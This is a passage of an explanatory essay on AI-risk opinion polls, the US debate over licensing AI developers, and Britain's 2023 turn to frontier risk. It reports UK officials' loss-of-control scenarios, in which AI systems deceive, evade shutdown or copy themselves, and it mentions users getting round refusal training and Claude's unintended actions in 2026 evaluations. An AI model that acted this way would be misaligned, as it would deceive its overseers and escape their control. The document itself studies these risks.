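| Poll in April 2023 | What the question said about the dispute | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, first poll | Over 1,000 technology leaders want a pause and fear "profound risks" | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, second poll | The same | 61% | 19% |
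| YouGov, second poll | The same, plus critics who think the letter overstated the risks | 60% | 20% |
| YouGov, second poll | Nothing | 57% | 22% |
| Elsey and Moss | "Some" technology leaders want a pause and others do not | 51% | 25% |

Support was 57% without a quotation from the letter's supporters and 61% with one. About 333 people saw each wording, so a difference of up to seven points could easily be chance, and the result is little evidence that the quotation mattered. Support for the identical wording fell by eight points between the two polls. The second poll came a little later and asked different questions first, and either change could have affected support more than the wording did. Supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one in every version.

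The answer options had a much larger effect. AI Impacts reports that when the research company Public First included an option to continue AI development at about the same pace, 39% chose it, while 33% wanted to slow development and 11% wanted to accelerate it. When the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between slowing down and going faster, 72% chose to slow down.

Later polls on halting development differ in the same way. A poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the organiser of the pause letter, found that just under two-thirds of Americans favoured an immediate pause until AI was proven safe. In September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave people four options for what AI companies should do. Only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will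 AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted slower development rather than a halt. So most people will accept a pause if the alternative is no pause, but many of them would prefer something milder.

The way a poll describes AI may also affect the answers. In January 2023 a Monmouth University poll described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% of respondents expected it to do more good than harm. Elsey and Moss asked a similar question in April, with a finer scale of answers, and got 48%.

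Some of these pollsters campaign on the issue. AI Impacts describes the AI Policy Institute as an advocacy organisation that favours caution, and says Public First, Rethink Priorities and Data for Progress may have agendas too. The institute calls its work independent. Its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) finds that 86% of 1,007 likely voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. In the same month that Quinnipiac found 30% in favour of stopping, Data for Progress found that more than two-thirds of voters supported a bill in Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams.

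The campaigners' figures are not always the highest. Rethink Priorities found less support for a pause than YouGov did, and when the AI Policy Institute asked in 2023 about a "legally enforced" pause, it found only 49% in favour. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Campaigners' influence is easier to see in the questions they ask and the answer options they offer.

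### The public and the experts

The best comparison of expert and public opinion comes from the Pew Research Center, which does not take policy positions. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to 5,410 US adults and 1,013 experts between August and October 2024. The experts lived in the United States and had written for or presented at one or more of 21 AI conferences.

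| Answer | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| AI will be good for the United States over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| Very or extremely concerned about lost jobs | 56% | 25% |
| Very or extremely concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Very or extremely concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Little or no confidence that companies will use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |
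| Little or no confidence that government will regulate it well | 62% | 53% |

The experts were far more hopeful than the public about what AI would do for people, but only slightly more trusting of companies and the government. Majorities of both groups worried more that regulation would be too weak than that it would be excessive. Among the experts, 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence in the companies, compared with 39% of those in business. Pew did not weight the experts' answers, so their figures describe only the people who replied.

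None of these answers concerns extinction, and the comparison between researchers and the public is much weaker on that question. The closest match to Rethink Priorities' question to the public about extinction by 2100 is AI Impacts' October 2023 question to researchers about the next hundred years. The researchers' median was 5%, compared with the public's 15%, even though the researchers' question also counted permanent disempowerment. These figures suggest that the public was more worried. But if the survey that found a public median of 1% is more accurate, the public was less worried, and the 2023 polls are not enough to tell which is true.

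### Opinion in 2026

Quinnipiac reported on 30 September 2026 that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". This total of 73% does not show that fear has risen since YouGov's 46% in April 2023, because AI "could potentially threaten" survival without bringing about the end of the human race. The 2023 Reuters/Ipsos question is closer in meaning to Quinnipiac's, and 61% agreed with it. Quinnipiac's respondents worried more about people using AI to harm humanity than about autonomous AI agents doing so, by 52% to 33%.

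YouGov gives better evidence of a change, at least among American liberals. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about that possibility rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. In the 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 70% of Donald Trump's voters agreed that AI could threaten humankind, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's.

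The parties also differ over the speed of development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a poll of 2,140 adults conducted on 24–28 September by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. It found that 64% said AI was developing too fast in the United States, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while a quarter said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. The poll drew on a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling, which makes it more trustworthy than the volunteer polls of 2023. The result is also harder to dismiss as a product of missing options, since people could say that the pace was about right. Public First offered a similar middle answer in 2023, when 33% wanted AI to slow down, but it asked what should happen rather than how people judged the existing pace.

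Americans in both parties still gave other issues priority. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. The title is unfair to some of them, since a voter can care about extinction and still choose the rent and a sick parent's medical bills as their top two issues. Still, it is hard to believe that a quarter of the electorate sincerely expects AI to kill everyone yet ranks two other issues above it.

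In April 2026, King's College London surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over in the United Kingdom. Of these, 41% were afraid of AI, 48% would rather avoid technologies based on it, and 24% thought it was positive for humanity.

### What moves people to act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which warnings about AI would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they showed 18 messages to 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

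Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling. This method forces people to choose between messages, whereas someone rating them one at a time can give them all top marks. A message scores zero if people pick it as most and least compelling equally often.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children, which did well however the team phrased them. Messages about existential risk came last. The theme ranked worst or second-worst for most groups and reached only fourth place among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this to people avoiding reminders of their own death, underestimating how quickly exponential growth adds up, and finding it hard to engage with a danger that nobody has experienced.

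Nuclear war is a possible counterexample to the third reason, because it also threatens everyone and yet produced a mass movement. The team considers the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which affected both opinion and policy, and replies that audiences then knew about Hiroshima and that many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. If that is correct, the strangeness of the AI scenario is a bigger obstacle than the size of the disaster, and warnings of extinction could become more effective after a serious accident.

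The test only ranks themes against one another, so existential risk could come last and still move some people. Each theme had only three messages, and a single unpopular line about AI as a therapist pulled down the average for mental health. Most importantly, the team measured what people said would move them, without requiring them to act. The team's focus groups also give a reason for caution about jobs, the winning theme. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat with politics, and they tended to think that retraining was their own responsibility.

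## The American dispute over licensing AI developers

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement, a US Senate subcommittee asked three witnesses what rules Congress should write for AI. Its chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a speech written by ChatGPT and read by a program in a copy of his voice. The witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them", according to the official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024).

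### Three proposals

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms. Altman wanted a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. He also wanted audits by independent experts and tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape. Marcus wanted a safety review before a company released a product to 100 million people, similar to the Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines. He also wanted an agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them, and funding for research on trustworthy AI.

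Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, an approach IBM called "precision regulation". A bank that used a model to decide who gets a loan would have to assess the effects and test for bias, regardless of who built the model. Using the same model to suggest recipes in a shop would bring very few requirements. She thought existing regulators could handle most of this, though she agreed that they lacked resources and powers. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether developers should need a licence, she answered "some of them, potentially, yes".

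A rule on developers, unlike a rule on uses, applies before anyone knows what people will do with a model. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected on the day of the hearing that one agency could no more regulate all AI than it could regulate all human decision-making, because regulators need to know their industry. Andrew Ng, who had opposed the pause, made the same case to senators in December. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ng (2023) compared AI models to electric motors. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but governments regulate medical devices and weapons rather than license motors by horsepower.

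The comparison works for banks and hospitals, which a regulator can identify and fine. It is weaker for criminals, who do not report how they use a model. Senator Mazie Hirono pointed out that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, so a regulator can't easily sort tools by use. A rule on uses also misses harm that occurs before a product has users, and some of Claude's unintended actions in 2026 happened during Anthropic's own evaluations.

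Altman told Hirono that he wanted licences for the much more powerful systems he expected later, not for what models could do in 2023. Senator Jon Ossoff asked how a law would identify those systems. Altman thought a compute threshold would be easiest, though Congress would have to keep adjusting it. He thought a list of dangerous capabilities would be more accurate, and suggested the ability to manipulate people's beliefs and the ability to help create new biological agents.

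Senator Josh Hawley doubted that any agency would work, because agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". He preferred to let people harmed by AI sue the companies. Marcus replied that a lawsuit can take a decade and that existing law had gaps, such as how to handle mass misinformation. Hawley thought the threat of lawsuits would change companies' behaviour long before a verdict. That may be true when the harm has an identifiable victim and the company can afford to pay, but the threat does little to deter a company from risking a disaster that would bankrupt it many times over.

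### How licensing would work

*Frontier AI Regulation*, published that July, gave the most detailed account of what a licence might involve. Its 24 authors, led by Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, included academics and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Not all of them endorsed every claim. The paper gave three reasons why rules on how AI is used would not be enough for the most capable models.

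The first is that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. Developers can't test for everything, and users keep finding new abilities after release, sometimes by connecting a model to other software. Marcus had given the senators an example. A few weeks after OpenAI let ChatGPT use outside tools, somebody built Auto-GPT, a free program that let a model reach the internet and work with source code.

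Safeguards are also unreliable. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings that get around this training, and a developer can't guard against an ability it hasn't discovered. Finally, models spread. Training one cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running it cost far less, so many more people could misuse a model than could build one. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, but users posted them online within about a week.

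Anderljung and colleagues proposed that developers, academics and consumer representatives agree on safety standards, developers report to the government, and the government enforce the standards, through licences if necessary. In the strictest version, a company would need a development licence before a very large training run. To get one, it would have to show that it could protect the model from theft and had assessed the risks. It could then train the model and test it for dangerous abilities, and outside experts would check the results. It would need a deployment licence to release the model widely. After release, it would have to report serious accidents, and the regulator could withdraw the licence.

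Most existing licences cover deployment. A company can invent a medicine freely but needs approval to sell it. Licences for development are rarer, but American law requires special certification for experimental aircraft and registration for laboratories that hold certain dangerous germs. Anderljung and colleagues thought AI might need both kinds, because thieves can steal a model before its release and a company can use one internally without releasing it.

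"Frontier AI Regulation" did not call for immediate licensing. It said that the models of 2023 did not yet seem to have abilities dangerous enough to justify licences, and that requiring them could be excessive. Licences would be warranted only if evidence pointed to a risk of large-scale harm and milder rules looked inadequate. The paper also warned that hasty regulation could fix bad rules in place and burden safety research. As written, the proposal was for proportionate regulation, and it was more cautious than some opponents made licensing sound.

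### How a licence could help the companies it restricts

In the best-known version of regulatory capture, a large company may gain from a rule that also costs it money. Much of the cost of obeying a rule is fixed, since a company needs lawyers, security staff and a testing team whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. A large company can spread that cost over its sales, but a small one may not survive it, and the large company can then take over its customers.

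Suppose a licence costs any developer $20 million a year. The two developers below are invented, and amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 2,400 | 50 |
| Costs without the licence | 2,000 | 40 |
| Profit without the licence | 400 | 10 |
| Profit with the licence | 380 | −10 |

The small developer closes. If customers worth $30 million move to the large developer, and serving them costs it $5 million, its profit rises to $405 million, $5 million more than before the rule existed. Its managers could therefore support licensing for selfish reasons, even if they also believed in it.

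The result depends on how much each developer pays for the licence. If it cost $1 million, the small developer would still make $9 million and stay in business, so the large one would gain no customers. If each developer paid 1% of its other costs, the large one would pay $20 million and the small one $400,000. Exempting small developers would also save the small one, but might not save a medium-sized rival that spends $285 million to make $300 million in sales. Paying the full $20 million would turn that company's $15 million profit into a $5 million loss. A licence with such an exemption can therefore spare companies too small to threaten the leaders but still stop those about to catch up.

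Companies can also capture a regulator by knowing more than it does. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, argues that AI is especially prone to this because the technology changes fast, a few companies have most of the resources, and lawmakers turn to those same companies for expertise. Blumenthal told the witnesses that the companies would "run circles around" even ten new agencies if the agencies lacked money and scientists.

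Supporters of licensing knew about both problems. Marcus warned at the hearing that Congress might only appear to act, while adding burdens that "only the big players" could bear. Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies for smaller developers, independent expertise, and a waiting period before regulators could take jobs with the companies they had regulated. The House of Lords committee later proposed safeguards of its own. Such measures reduce the danger, but they depend on a government willing to pay for them.

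### Who accused whom

Marc Andreessen, an investor whose firm Andreessen Horowitz backs AI companies, argued in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that big AI companies should be free to build as fast as they could but should not be allowed to set up a cartel protected by the government. In July, Fortune (2023) reported that he had compared the push for AI rules to the campaign to ban alcohol in the United States. Baptists supported Prohibition because they thought drinking was immoral, while bootleggers stood to get rich by selling alcohol illegally. Andreessen thought that sincere believers in AI doom were playing the part of the Baptists and that others, like the bootleggers, stood to profit from the rules they wanted.

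In a post on 29 October, Yann LeCun accused Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting regulatory capture, as Futurism reported. He told scientists worried about AI risk, including Hinton and Bengio, that they were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open AI research. He warned that if those people succeeded, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control people's "entire digital diet", according to DailyAI.

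Ng called licensing a "massively, colossally dumb idea" in an interview that SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that month. In his written statement to the senators, he argued that large companies were exaggerating the danger to "pull up the ladder" behind them. He acknowledged that some people who promoted such fears were sincere.

Ng also thought the danger was far too small to justify licences. He estimated a one in ten million chance that AI would take over and cause human extinction within a century. To get this figure, he multiplied three probabilities: 0.1% that a leading system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity, 1% that other leading systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it, and 1% that the dangerous system gains the means to do it. Ng described the calculation as hypothetical and his assumptions as debatable. Making each step ten times as likely would raise the result a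 thousandfold, to one in ten thousand. The steps may also be connected. If several companies train their systems in similar ways, the fault that makes one system dangerous could stop the others from raising the alarm.

In the same month as LeCun's post, Ng and LeCun signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which eventually had 1,821 signatures. It warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power and harm competition. The signatories included people from Meta, France's Mistral AI and Andreessen Horowitz, all of which stood to gain from light rules on open models. Commercial interest can't explain the whole list, though, because it also included the security expert Bruce Schneier, the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa and Joy Buolamwini, who campaigns against biased algorithms.

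Altman had already answered part of the accusation in May. He said that regulation should focus on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and that Congress should not slow down small companies or open-source projects. But he added that small developers would "still need to comply with things", without saying what, because a small model can also do great harm. He also told Senator Cory Booker that having few companies at the frontier had benefits as well as dangers, since the government would have fewer to watch. This is a reasonable point about safety, but it also suits OpenAI's interests as one of those companies.

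Many supporters of strict rules had no AI products to sell. Hinton had left Google, Bengio was a university professor, and Jason Matheny, who also called for licensing, headed the research organisation RAND. In September 2023 Stuart Russell complained that technology companies had obstructed regulation for so long that officials were now "running around like headless chickens" (Taylor, 2023, *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can’t agree*). A company that would profit from a rule may still be right that the rule is necessary. Seat belt makers benefit from laws that require seat belts, but crash tests show whether the belts save lives.

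The accusers also had commercial interests. Meta was giving away its models while competing with OpenAI, and Andreessen's firm and Ng's AI Fund invested in startups. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues question the sincerity of companies whose accusations of capture seem self-serving, and cite statements by Andreessen and LeCun as examples. They define capture as a policy against the public interest that results from industry's influence. By this definition, a company also captures policy when its lobbying prevents a necessary safety rule.

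In early 2024 Wei and colleagues interviewed experts from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. In most of the 17 interviews, the experts worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none, which is the opposite of Ng's fear. Most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The sample is small and excludes anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, so it is weak evidence of how common these opinions were. But the interviews show that the same suspicion of large companies can support either side of the licensing debate.

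### Open-weight models

Licensing particularly threatened open-weight models, because a developer that has published the weights can no longer meet some licence conditions. The recall power Marcus proposed would work for ChatGPT but not for LLaMA, because Meta could not withdraw copies that others had downloaded. Congress could therefore end the open release of the most capable models without mentioning it, by requiring developers to keep control of what they release.

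Mozilla's signatories accepted that people can abuse open models, but pointed out that they can abuse closed ones too. They argued that public access makes technology safer by letting independent researchers find faults. Ng added that some of the most secure software is open source, because when anyone can look for a flaw, somebody soon repairs it.

That argument is strong for ordinary software, where the repaired version usually replaces the faulty one. If researchers find that an open model can help someone make a virus, its developer can publish a safer version, but a criminal can keep using the old one. Anderljung and colleagues considered open release an important public good in most cases. For frontier AI, they suggested waiting until developers could show that release was safe, just as security researchers keep a flaw secret until the software's maker has fixed it.

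OpenAI had mixed reasons for secrecy. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, said that OpenAI had been "flat out" wrong to share its early work openly and that such models would one day make it easy to do great harm. But he also said, in remarks Fortune (2023) quoted in September, that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". This supports the critics' suspicion about why the company kept its models closed in 2023, though it does not show that open release would stay safe as models improved.

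In March 2024, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology urged the White House and Congress to use "great caution" in regulating open models (Mozilla, 2024). Four months later, the US government took a similar position when NTIA advised against restricting them.

### Voluntary promises and a duty to report

The White House began by getting AI companies to make promises that were not legally binding. On 21 July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, agreed to test their models before release, with some outside help, and to protect unreleased weights from theft. At another hearing of the Senate subcommittee, on 12 September, Senator Amy Klobuchar mentioned that eight more companies had joined, including the chipmaker Nvidia, according to notes by Tiber Creek Group (2023).

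People at that hearing also used the word "licensing" loosely. PYMNTS's *US Senators Admit Tech Oversight Failures, Pledge Stronger Approach With AI* reports that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, supported a licensing agency for "advanced AI in high-risk scenarios". Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, would license a model for medical procedures but not one that controlled an apartment's temperature. Dally's licence was much closer to Montgomery's rules on uses than to Altman's agency.

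President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 went further than the promises, because it made reporting compulsory above its threshold of 10^26 operations. But it created no general licence, so companies did not need approval before training or releasing a model. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence.

Ng objected that the order judged risk by a model's size. The Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation, cited LeCun in warning that a few very large companies could end up controlling AI. This criticism applies poorly to the reporting duty, because a developer with the money for a training run above the threshold could also afford to report it. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested the same threshold in July, describing it as perhaps more computation than anyone had yet used to train a model,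 and the European Union later set a much lower one. The critics had better reason to worry about the future, because more companies would cross a fixed threshold as computation became cheaper, and a later government could start requiring developers to get permission.

The duty to report lasted less than fifteen months, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. He made opposition to AI regulation central to his policy.

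### Licensing under another name

By 2026 officials were worried that AI could automate cyberattacks on thousands of systems at once. The Al Habtoor Research Centre reports that on 2 June Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to thirty days before public release. Participation was voluntary, and the order stated that it created no licensing requirement. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that Trump could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress, and that the order cited no such authority.

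Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the measure a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of the model Mythos 5. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, reported that OpenAI had agreed under government pressure to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations.

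The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that these two cases revealed an involuntary system of approval. In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* also called the result licensing in practice. The administration could answer that the order obliged nobody to take part and that export controls are a separate law. But a company deciding whether to cooperate knew what had just happened to Anthropic. If it believed it could not release a model against the government's wishes, it effectively needed permission.

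The system differed greatly from the one Altman had requested in 2023. He had wanted an agency with specific tests and independent auditors, so that developers would know in advance what they had to prove. OpenAI now said that the kind of government access process that had emerged instead should not become "the long-term default". Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the new system "the worst version" of licensing, because officials acted after release and without clear criteria. It also suggested that the government was punishing Anthropic for insisting on limits to the military use of Claude.

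The 2023 accusation of capture explains little of this, because the restrictions fell on two of the market leaders and neither had written them. The American Enterprise Institute nevertheless revived the accusation in 2026, warning that government licensing could become a "competitive moat" that protects established companies. This could still happen if the government keeps the system and only large developers have the lawyers and contacts to negotiate with it. A published standard would reduce that advantage, because a new company could read the requirements.

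No such standard was available. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

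## The British government's turn to frontier risk

On 29 March 2023, the week newspapers reported the pause letter, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published Britain's first AI policy of the year, a white paper called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Like the rules IBM recommended to the US Senate in May, the policy focused on how AI was used. Ministers wanted existing regulators, such as those for data protection, competition and medicines, to apply five principles in their own fields, and they proposed no new regulator or law. A lender that used AI to refuse loans would answer to the same regulators as any other lender. Under the principles, AI systems should be safe and secure, suitably transparent, and fair; someone should be accountable for them; and people should be able to contest a harmful decision.

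Ministers expected to later require regulators by law to take the principles into account, but they wanted to try a voluntary version first. They mentioned existential risk only in passing, as an unlikely but severe danger for officials to monitor. Seven months later, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted American and Chinese officials at Bletchley Park to discuss, among other things, whether people might lose control of AI.

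### From adoption to safety

On 24 April the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, based on the team that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines. Its main purpose was to build Britain's own capability in foundation models and to get public services and businesses using them. Ministers also wanted the models to be safe and reliable.

The government's emphasis then shifted quickly towards frontier risk. On 24 May, six days before the extinction statement, Sunak met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, and the official account listed dangers from disinformation to "existential threats". In June he announced the summit and appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead the taskforce. Hogarth had argued in the *Financial Times* that April for slowing the race to "God-like AI". In September Hogarth renamed the taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its new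 advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

The government also disbanded the AI Council, an independent committee of experts that had advised ministers since 2019. In September it closed the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which had been set up to advise on the responsible use of data and AI. Members' terms were ending anyway and the centre's staff carried on working, so the closures do not prove that anyone wanted to silence them. But ministers lost two groups with broad interests and gained one drawn mainly from AI research and national security, so former members would have had fewer ways to raise concerns such as unfair hiring software.

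Officials also had practical reasons to choose safety testing. Britain had no company to match OpenAI, and the European Union was well ahead in writing a general AI law. Within months, and without asking Parliament for new powers, the government could build a team of scientists to examine models that others had made.

### What officials wrote about loss of control

In the week before the summit, the government published three papers on the risks of AI. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, claimed in a government press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, that Britain was the first country to summarise these risks formally. One paper drew partly on intelligence assessments and predicted that generative AI would make attackers more capable by 2025. The other two dealt with loss of control. Officials labelled both as not representing government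 policy.

The main discussion paper had an unusually mixed set of reviewers. Bengio and Christiano commented on the draft, and so did Arvind Narayanan, who had called the pause letter misleading. The UK government said that the reviewers had not endorsed the final paper.

Officials described two ways in which people might lose control. In the first, organisations gradually hand decisions to AI because it is cheaper or better than their staff. Each handover makes the next one easier and makes it harder to go back. Max Tegmark had described a similar slow scenario before the Munk debate, and it does not require an AI with goals of its own. Officials could point to early cases, such as medical algorithms that had misdiagnosed American patients and recommendation systems that had led people to more extremist content. They compared the difficulty of reversing course to climate change, where recognising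 the problem has not been enough to stop it.

In the second scenario, AI systems actively reduce human control. Officials reasoned that a system would need both a disposition to do this and the ability to succeed against people trying to stop it. The disposition could come from a malicious person's instructions or from a goal that the developers never intended. Officials offered only early signs of the ability. One user of a companion chatbot called himself "happily retired from human relationships". In an online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from an opinionated language model, and many moved towards its opinion. Models could keep up a lie in simple games. No system could copy itself and survive on the internet, though some could complete some of the steps.

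Officials judged that these abilities were too weak to pose a significant risk in 2023. A catastrophe would also require AI to control something like armed forces or financial systems, and officials called this a "hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". They noted that many experts thought it very unlikely and that some considered it a distraction from present harms, and they recommended more research.

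The Government Office for Science's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) draws on interviews with more than 50 experts. Their estimates of when artificial general intelligence, or AI that roughly matches people across most tasks, would arrive ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. Officials warned that many of those who expected it to arrive soon had a commercial interest in it. The officials found "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI, but added that many experts considered one highly unlikely. To threaten humanity's existence, a system would have to outpace every countermeasure, gain control of critical systems and avoid being switched off.

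"Insufficient evidence to rule out" a risk could describe a chance of one in ten or one in a million. That can justify paying scientists to look for evidence, which is how the government used it, but it doesn't give ministers an estimate of the risk. The annex also contains five scenarios for 2030, which are not forecasts. It omits largely benign scenarios because the purpose was for policymakers to test their plans against trouble. In one scenario, open-source developers combine AI tools into autonomous agents that criminals use for severe cyberattacks. In another, AI works as intended and puts many people out of work.

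Sunak gave a speech on 26 October to introduce the papers. He described losing control of a superintelligent system as the most unlikely and extreme case, and told people not to lose sleep over it. He announced that Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute. He also said that the government would not rush to regulate, because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. The government had become more worried about AI since March, but it was no keener to legislate.

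### What governments agreed at Bletchley

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023, as did the European Union. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" if people deliberately misused them or failed to control them. They also listed fairness, bias, privacy and human rights among the issues to address.

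The signatories promised little and set no binding rules for companies. They agreed to work together to identify the risks and study them scientifically, and to support an international research network. Each country would develop its own policies according to the risks, cooperating "as appropriate" and accepting that national approaches might differ. The signatories said that developers of frontier AI had a particularly strong responsibility for safety and encouraged them to be open about their plans. They also agreed to meet again in 2024.

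On the second day a smaller group of governments and leading AI companies agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. China was not part of that agreement. Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute, which took over the taskforce's safety work, while the department kept the job of finding uses for AI in public services. Governments also asked Bengio to lead an international report on the science.

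The summit discussions went further than the declaration. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) gives summaries, agreed with the chairs, of the first day's eight roundtables. Participants in the session on loss of control, led by Josephine Teo of Singapore, said that existing models were fairly easy to control because they needed people to prompt them and usually failed at long plans. They still thought it might be suitable to restrict or even pause some frontier development while safety research continued, which the leaders of the largest laboratories had declined to do seven months earlier.

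That summary repeats, almost word for word, the statement in the science office's annex that there is insufficient evidence to rule out an existential threat. It replaces the annex's next sentence, that many experts see such a threat as highly unlikely, with the remark that researchers are actively discussing the question. Both versions are accurate, but someone who read only the summary would think expert opinion was more evenly divided.

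Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired a roundtable on AI's effects on society. Its participants used the language of extinction risk to describe present harms, calling known frontier AI "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". They wanted governments to make better use of existing law on privacy, liability and intellectual property, and to involve citizens.

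Donelan chaired the session on what developers should do. Participants concluded that company safety policies needed to improve within months, and that they were only a baseline and did not "replace the need for governments to set standards and regulate". This is hard to reconcile with Sunak's reluctance to legislate, though governments can set standards without passing a law. Scientists at another roundtable thought companies should have to prove their products safe, and wanted off switches that nobody could remove.

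### The objections

The most common complaint was that the summit's scope was too narrow. The government had chosen to focus on misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on loss of control. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, wanted "AI safety" to include harm from existing systems as well. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute also thought the summit too narrow. When the Ada Lovelace Institute examined the white paper in July, it found that large parts of the economy, including recruitment, had no regulator clearly responsible for applying the five principles. Testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities would not fill that gap.

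Others objected to the guest list. On 30 October the Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and the campaign group Connected by Data published an open letter to Sunak, signed by more than 100 organisations and individuals. They called the summit a "closed door event" that marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, such as people whom an algorithm had fired or had rated a bad loan risk because of their postcode.

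The same signatories thought that companies had shaped the agenda, since the businesses that built frontier systems were now helping to decide how governments should think about them. Laurie Clarke had reported in *Politico* that September that people close to the effective altruism movement had influenced Sunak's plans. The two accusations differ because believers in AI doom and companies seeking an advantage have different aims, though Marc Andreessen's story of Baptists and bootleggers includes both groups. Sunak ended the second day by interviewing Elon Musk on a stage in London, which did little to ease the suspicion.

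Trade unionists thought that ministers were too close to the technology companies, but the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, feared that ministers would scare off the companies' customers. It argued that a focus on existential risk would slow the adoption of AI, which the taskforce had been meant to promote in April.

Finally, critics pointed out that the summit had produced no binding rules. Nobody disputed this, but supporters and opponents disagreed about whether it should have produced any.

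### What the defenders answered

Matt Clifford, an investor who prepared the summit as Sunak's representative, rejected the charge that it dealt with the distant future, saying that it concerned "next year's models". This is a fair description of the sessions on misuse. Participants in one thought that GPT-4 already made it slightly easier for unskilled attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design weapons, and expected the danger to grow as models improved. The description fits Teo's roundtable on loss of control less well, since participants there doubted whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human control.

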